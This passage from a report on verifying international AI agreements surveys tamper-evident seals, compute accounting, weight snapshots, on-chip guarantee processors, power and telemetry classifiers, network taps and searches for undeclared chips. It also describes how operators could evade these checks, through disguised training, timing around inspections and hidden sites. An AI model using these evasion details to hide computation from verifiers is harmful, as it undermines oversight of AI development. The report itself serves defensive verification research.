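If the operator owns the building, the verifier can try to make sure nobody opens the servers unnoticed. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could vouch for hardware outside the cloud by combining attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors. They compare this to Apple's controls on the hardware of its Private Cloud Compute servers. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach add that outsiders cannot independently verify Apple's controls, so a rival state would need an arrangement that its own inspectors could check.

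The seal needs a pattern that is hard to copy, such as random scratches or particles. An inspector photographs the pattern and compares it on the next visit. The enclosure has to cover the CPU and its memory as well as the GPUs, because sealing only the GPUs would leave the CPU's signing key exposed.

Cameras can cover the time between visits, but at the speed reported for TEE.fail, a 15-minute gap in the footage could be enough to steal a key. The operator also supplies the camera's power and network connection. The camera therefore needs its own protected key to sign the footage, and the parties have to agree in advance on what happens after an outage.

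Repairs are a practical difficulty because technicians have to open AI servers to replace failed parts. If 1 percent of the 1,250 servers needed opening each week, inspectors would have to supervise or reseal 12 or 13 servers a week at this site alone. The operator could instead leave a failed server sealed and out of service until the inspectors' next visit, but would lose some capacity.

Inspectors could save time by checking a random sample of seals. A sample of 125 of the 1,250 servers would almost certainly include at least one opened server if the operator had opened 100, but the chance would be only 10 percent if the operator had opened one. Sampling therefore deters large-scale tampering but gives weak protection against the theft of a single key. Laboratory tests of sample chips may not help with key theft either, because an attack on the memory connections doesn't have to alter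 the processor.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A tamper-proof device would protect its secrets even from an attacker with unlimited time and equipment. No real device meets that standard, so engineers usually aim to make tampering require a lot of both. An attacker may be able to extract the secrets from a tamper-evident device, but the attack leaves signs that an inspector can recognize. Some enclosures also erase the keys when a sensor detects an intrusion.

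Researchers are trying to get closer to tamper-proof chips. One approach regenerates a key from tiny random variations in the silicon instead of storing it, and probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. According to the forum post, one project to build a signing device of this kind will take four years, and a complete TEE built this way still needs a feasibility study.

If, as Ansari argues, a state could not afford to attack thousands of chips, states may not need to wait for tamper-proof chips before making an agreement. A state may decide not to tamper if it expects inspectors to find the evidence and expects to face consequences. The International Atomic Energy Agency already relies on detection at nuclear sites, where its seals and cameras reveal tampering but do not physically prevent a state from taking material.

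This argument is weaker for stolen keys, as noted earlier, and it also depends on how soon inspectors check the machines. If they came once a year, an operator could open its servers just after a visit and finish a three-month training run long before anyone saw a broken seal. A state that was ready to abandon the agreement by then would have little reason to fear discovery. The parties would need to base the interval between inspections on how long an operator would take to do something harmful with unchecked machines. That time will probably get shorter as chips and training methods improve.

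## Completeness: whether anything else is running

An attestation report is evidence about the machine that sends it. Rules on AI development often require that something did not happen on any machine, such as an undeclared training run. The argument's seventh premise, that no relevant work runs elsewhere, therefore needs evidence of completeness, meaning that the operator has reported all relevant computation.

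To show that nobody trained an undeclared model, a verifier needs evidence about every chip that could have done the training, covering all the hours when it could have done so. The verifier may be unable to account for some hours on the chips it knows about, or may not know about some of the chips.

### A site with 1,000 accelerators

Suppose an operator declares a site with 1,000 H100s that serve a model to customers, and all 1,000 pass attestation. The operator says 100 of them are idle for eight hours each night, but uses them during those hours to train an undeclared model. The GPUs' attestation reports stay the same, because they cover firmware and not the workload.

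Suppose instead that all 1,000 chips do what the operator says, but 200 more are training the undeclared model in another building. Every report the verifier receives is accurate, but none covers those 200 chips.

The night work uses 292,000 chip-hours a year, or about 12,200 chip-days, which is 3.3 percent of the site's capacity. The other building supplies 73,000 chip-days a year. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) estimates that H100s at full speed would need about 3,640 chip-days to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and 29,600 to train PaLM, a larger Google model from 2022. At that speed, which real training does not reach, the night work could train three models of GPT-3's size in a year, and the other building could train two of PaLM's size.

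Whether this gap matters depends on the rule being enforced. As Ansari notes, the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The 200 hidden chips could perform only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, so a verifier enforcing that threshold could ignore them. If the threshold were lower, smaller gaps would matter.

| Evidence | Could it reveal the night work? | Could it reveal the other building? |
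|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware attestation | No | No |
| A signed record of each chip's work | Yes, if the operator cannot suppress entries | No, if those chips keep no records |
| Power sensors at the declared site | Probably, because the "idle" chips draw power | No |
| Taps on the declared site's network | Possibly, when data or results move | Only if the two sites exchange data |
| Records of chip sales and transfers | No | Yes, if the records are complete |
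| Satellite images | No | Very unlikely at this size |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possibly | Possibly |

### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center operator accounts for its chips roughly as a company accounts for its money. The operator keeps a register of what the chips did, lets a verifier check the entries, and then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

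In a 30-day month, the site in the example has 720,000 chip-hours. If the verifier confirms 650,000 of them, the remaining 70,000 equal about 2,900 chip-days, too few to train GPT-3. But an operator can pause a training run and continue it later, and twelve such months would leave 35,000 chip-days, more than training PaLM would take. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained hours over the whole period in which a run could take place.

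A power sensor may be enough to confirm the hours when a chip was idle, but hours spent on a declared workload are harder to confirm. A verifier might have to rerun part of the workload in a data center that both sides trust, and Scher and Thiergart say such a facility would be hard to set up.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

Shavit's 2023 paper is the origin of many later proposals for signed accounts of whole workloads. It starts from the fact that a chip used for training holds part of the model's current weights in its memory. The scheme works as follows:

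1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly stops the work and copies the weights in memory.
2. The firmware hashes the copy. It stores the hash where only firmware can write, or the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The operator keeps the copy.
3. For each logged hash, the operator must supply a matching training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings and a series of saved weights. At first it gives the verifier only hashes of these.
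4. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. In a cluster that both sides trust, the verifier repeats a few segments of the training and checks that each one leads approximately to the next set of saved weights. Programs there also check whether the run followed the rules, so the verifier never sees the raw data.

A snapshot with no valid transcript is evidence of an undeclared run. In the example, some of the chips that ran at night would hold hashes of a model the operator had not declared. The verifier would miss the 200 chips elsewhere unless it knew that the operator owned them. Shavit therefore adds a directory of chip owners, which governments would build by tracking chips from the factory.

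### How many chips to inspect

The inspectors do not have to visit every chip, because a large training run leaves snapshots on many of them. Let q be the share of the operator's chips that took part in a forbidden run, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and m the number of days the inspection covers. As with the randomly timed attestation checks described earlier, a chip that took part holds at least one snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−fm). A randomly chosen chip therefore holds incriminating evidence with probability:

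x = q × (1 − e^(−fm))

The earlier formula for taking sample chips apart then gives the number of chips, s, that inspectors must examine to reach a detection probability p:

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − x)

Shavit suggests one snapshot every ten days, so f is 0.1. Over 30 days, a chip that trained around the clock would have a 95 percent chance of holding a snapshot. The chips in the example train for a third of each day, which lowers the chance to 63 percent. They make up a tenth of the site, so x is about 0.063, and inspectors need to examine 36 of the 1,000 chips for a 90 percent chance of catching the operator.

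Shavit's full formula also allows for runs that last through several rounds of inspection. The table gives some results for a year-long run with a 90 percent chance of detection. The last two runs are projections for larger models.

| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year if the owner has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
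| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easy to catch because they need so many chips. Small runs on a large stock of chips take many inspections to catch, and the world's stock is growing. Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Doubling the number of chips of a given speed doubles the inspections needed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

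Early snapshots do not prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped before the run reached the threshold. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs at least twice the threshold. The calculation also assumes that the operator cannot invent a false transcript that fits a real snapshot, and Shavit leaves a provably secure defense against this as an open problem.

Exemptions pose the most serious problem for completeness. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these from AI training. Until someone solved this, some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator let the verifier monitor.

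### A processor that watches the chip

Petrie and colleagues' 2025 proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) moves the logging out of the AI chip's own firmware. Each AI chip and its memory would share a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also read some of the AI chip's internal state. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the device's secrets, including its signing key.

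The guarantee processor has to monitor traffic between chips because one chip's work reveals little. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a large model is spread over many accelerators, each of which may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. In one design from that paper, the guarantee processor controls the exchange of encryption keys between chips, so it can identify which chips are working together. It can treat the AI chip as a black box, so chip designers would not have to disclose as much about their products.

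Guarantee processors on different chips could combine their records and sign a summary, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number. Petrie and colleagues say the processors could also sign a negative claim, that nobody has ever trained a model above a given size on a particular set of devices. If all 1,000 chips in the example had guarantee processors, this could expose the night work. The claim would not cover 200 ordinary chips outside the set.

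### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues describe a related idea, the hardware-backed workload certificate, in their 2025 report on six layers of verification. Secure boot and confidential computing would first give the verifier confidence in the chip's system software. That software can access the chip's memory and the programs running on it, so it could record traces of the chip's activity for confidential analysis. The verifier could then compare the record with what the operator declared.

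The difficult step is inferring facts about a workload from the contents of memory. Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem how system software could verify the workload's code and locate its model and data if the operator tries to obscure them. They also call for new open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, which chipmakers would have to adopt.

Little of this exists yet. The attested systems that researchers have built, such as the one by Chantasantitam and colleagues, sign records of jobs that an operator chooses to run through them, but don't produce a complete record of everything a chip has done. Shavit's scheme and the guarantee processor are still only designs. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the guarantee processor is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari's April 2026 review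 found no functional prototypes of on-chip metering, and no published answer to how much a guarantee processor would slow a chip down by handling all its traffic.

### Recognizing training from telemetry

Other researchers have tried to detect undeclared training from its physical effects, which doesn't require new chips. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such methods against operators who disguise their work, but several studies have since done so.

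In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish training from everything else. It uses nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic with the CPU. These readings reveal nothing about the model's weights or data. Rahman and Tajdari collected them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, covering 162 workloads and about 117 GPU-hours.

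The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It works partly because training uses more energy. For the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as much computation as running the finished model, since the computer also has to work out how to change each weight.

Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both evader and verifier over five rounds, designing 20 families of disguises and retraining the classifier after each round. Against the hardest disguises, which were designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked, it detected between 43 and 87 percent of training if it had not seen that disguise before. It detected at least 99.6 percent of training spread over several GPUs. This is encouraging for a verifier, because a large run needs many GPUs, though the tests used at most eight.

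False alarms would be a problem at the site in the example. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the samples that contained no training. If 900 chips were only serving customers, it would flag about 28 of them at any given moment. The verifier would need to look for repeated alarms or use a second kind of evidence before accusing anyone.

The results are also reliable only if the operator has not altered the readings. A cloud company can use the method on its customers because they do not control the host. An operator that owns the machines can make its software report false numbers, so checking that operator would require protected and signed readings, like those from the secure meters described earlier. Rahman and Tajdari add that the monitoring software would need a secure start-up process.

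### Measuring current from outside

A verifier can use its own sensor to avoid relying on the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. Training was recognizable mainly by the brief drop in current while the GPU updates the weights.

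Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They tested each disguise against a classifier that had seen the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a test for the weight update raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so an operator using them would need more chips or more time.

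The tests covered only one GPU and a limited set of disguises. A real inspectorate would also need physical access to the servers and probably a continuous presence on site.

Both studies taught a classifier to recognize training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded what the declared work looks like on the operator's own GPU and flagged anything different. This suits a completeness check because the verifier does not have to foresee every kind of forbidden work. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

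The monitor depends on a good reference recording. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the reference, the monitor raised the alarm during almost all honest idle time, so the verifier could at least see that something was wrong. A corrupted reference was more dangerous, because the monitor could then miss training while appearing to work normally. The verifier can test for some failures by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off, but Kimpson found a case where this test did not reveal the problem.

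The experiment used a model with 168 million weights, far smaller than commercial models, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. Even a low rate of false alarms adds up at a large site, since one every 8.8 hours on each GPU would mean about 114 an hour across 1,000 GPUs.

### Metering a whole data center

A verifier could install far fewer sensors by measuring power where it enters the building. When many GPUs train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and the site's power use rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The program needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

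In simulations, the program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the program still detected 87 percent of the runs that used this disguise, with false alarms on about 0.1 percent of days. In a small training experiment, the disguise required 93 percent more computing to produce an equally good model.

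All the power data came from a mathematical model, not a real data center. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the program detects a regular rhythm, so a different kind of workload with a similar cycle would trigger it. The results also don't show whether the program would detect the night work in the example, because the simulated training runs accounted for at least 20 percent of the AI workload's power, while 100 busy chips among 1,000 would account for about 10 percent if the others were also busy.

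### Recording what enters and leaves

Undeclared work is of little use to an operator who cannot get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes network taps on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The taps would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator would store the traffic. Later, the verifier would pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would rerun the declared workload to check that it produced that data.

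The arithmetic is the same as for sampling chips. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one, however much traffic the site handles. But at a site that produced a billion records, 0.1 percent would be a million false ones.

The design is meant to avoid any processor that both sides would have to trust. Passive optical splitters, which copy light without processing it, let the operator see everything that goes to the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design has not yet been built. It also requires guards or cameras to stop anyone carrying a disk out of the building, and repeating AI computations exactly remains difficult.

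### On-chip guarantees or external checks

Researchers disagree about which approach to build first. On-chip guarantees are attractive mainly because they go wherever the chip goes. Baker and colleagues say that on-chip features offer the greatest transparency into how chips are used and could eventually leave the smallest margins of error. They could also help with chips in unknown locations. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its AI chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. A hidden chip would then have to stay in contact with whoever issued the updates, or stop working.

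A chip that only reports would help less. If its owner disconnected it, the verifier would notice only if a register listed the chip and someone asked why it had stopped reporting. The power to stop hidden chips would also revive the dispute over remote off switches.

Supporters of external checks reply that on-chip guarantees would arrive late and depend on hardware that rivals do not trust. Ansari cites estimates that imply the new features would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread, and chips sold before then would not have them. Cankaya and colleagues add that no single method of inspecting a chip gives enough assurance against a highly capable state.

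*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post, argues for a lower standard than perfect security, under which evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. A related proposal, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, relies on repeated computation, physical monitoring and simple analog parts that both sides can inspect.

Advocates of on-chip verification reply that someone has to find a chip before attaching a sensor to it. External checks are also intrusive, because they can require inspectors inside data centers, probes on servers and a secure facility that handles the operator's confidential data, all of which a government might refuse.

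For an agreement in the next few years, the case for external checks is stronger because they could work with the chips already installed. Scher and Thiergart likewise argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. They also suggest a compromise in which engineers add a version of the guarantee processor to existing chips. In 2024 they thought this version would take less than two years to design and test. The hardest case for either approach is an existing chip in an unknown place, because it has no guarantee processor and no inspector is there to check it.

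### Chips outside the declared sites

Finding undeclared chips is more a problem for intelligence agencies, customs officers and accountants than for engineers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring known chips cannot rule out work in secret data centers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls detecting undeclared facilities a critical challenge for agreements, and examines whether a state could hide one under the sea.

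Koopmanschap and Barten compared how well different kinds of enforcement would work as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, and concluded that the search for hidden facilities would fail first. Satellites reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At that rate, the 200 hidden chips in the example would use about 0.2 megawatts, and their building would look much like any other. A small site also employs fewer people who might report it.

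Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Several small sites can train one model together over a network, so even a complete list of large data centers could miss a training run. The supply chain is easier to watch, because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If sales records showed that the operator in the example had bought 1,200 chips, the verifier could ask where the other 200 were. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

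That first search would start from incomplete records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organization Epoch AI has identified facilities housing about 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for large sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It lists another 1.12 million under China and 3.36 million under smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

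By Shavit's figures, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 15 days at full speed, or in about 45 days at a third of that speed. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has counted, but a verifier has no evidence of what they are running until someone locates them.
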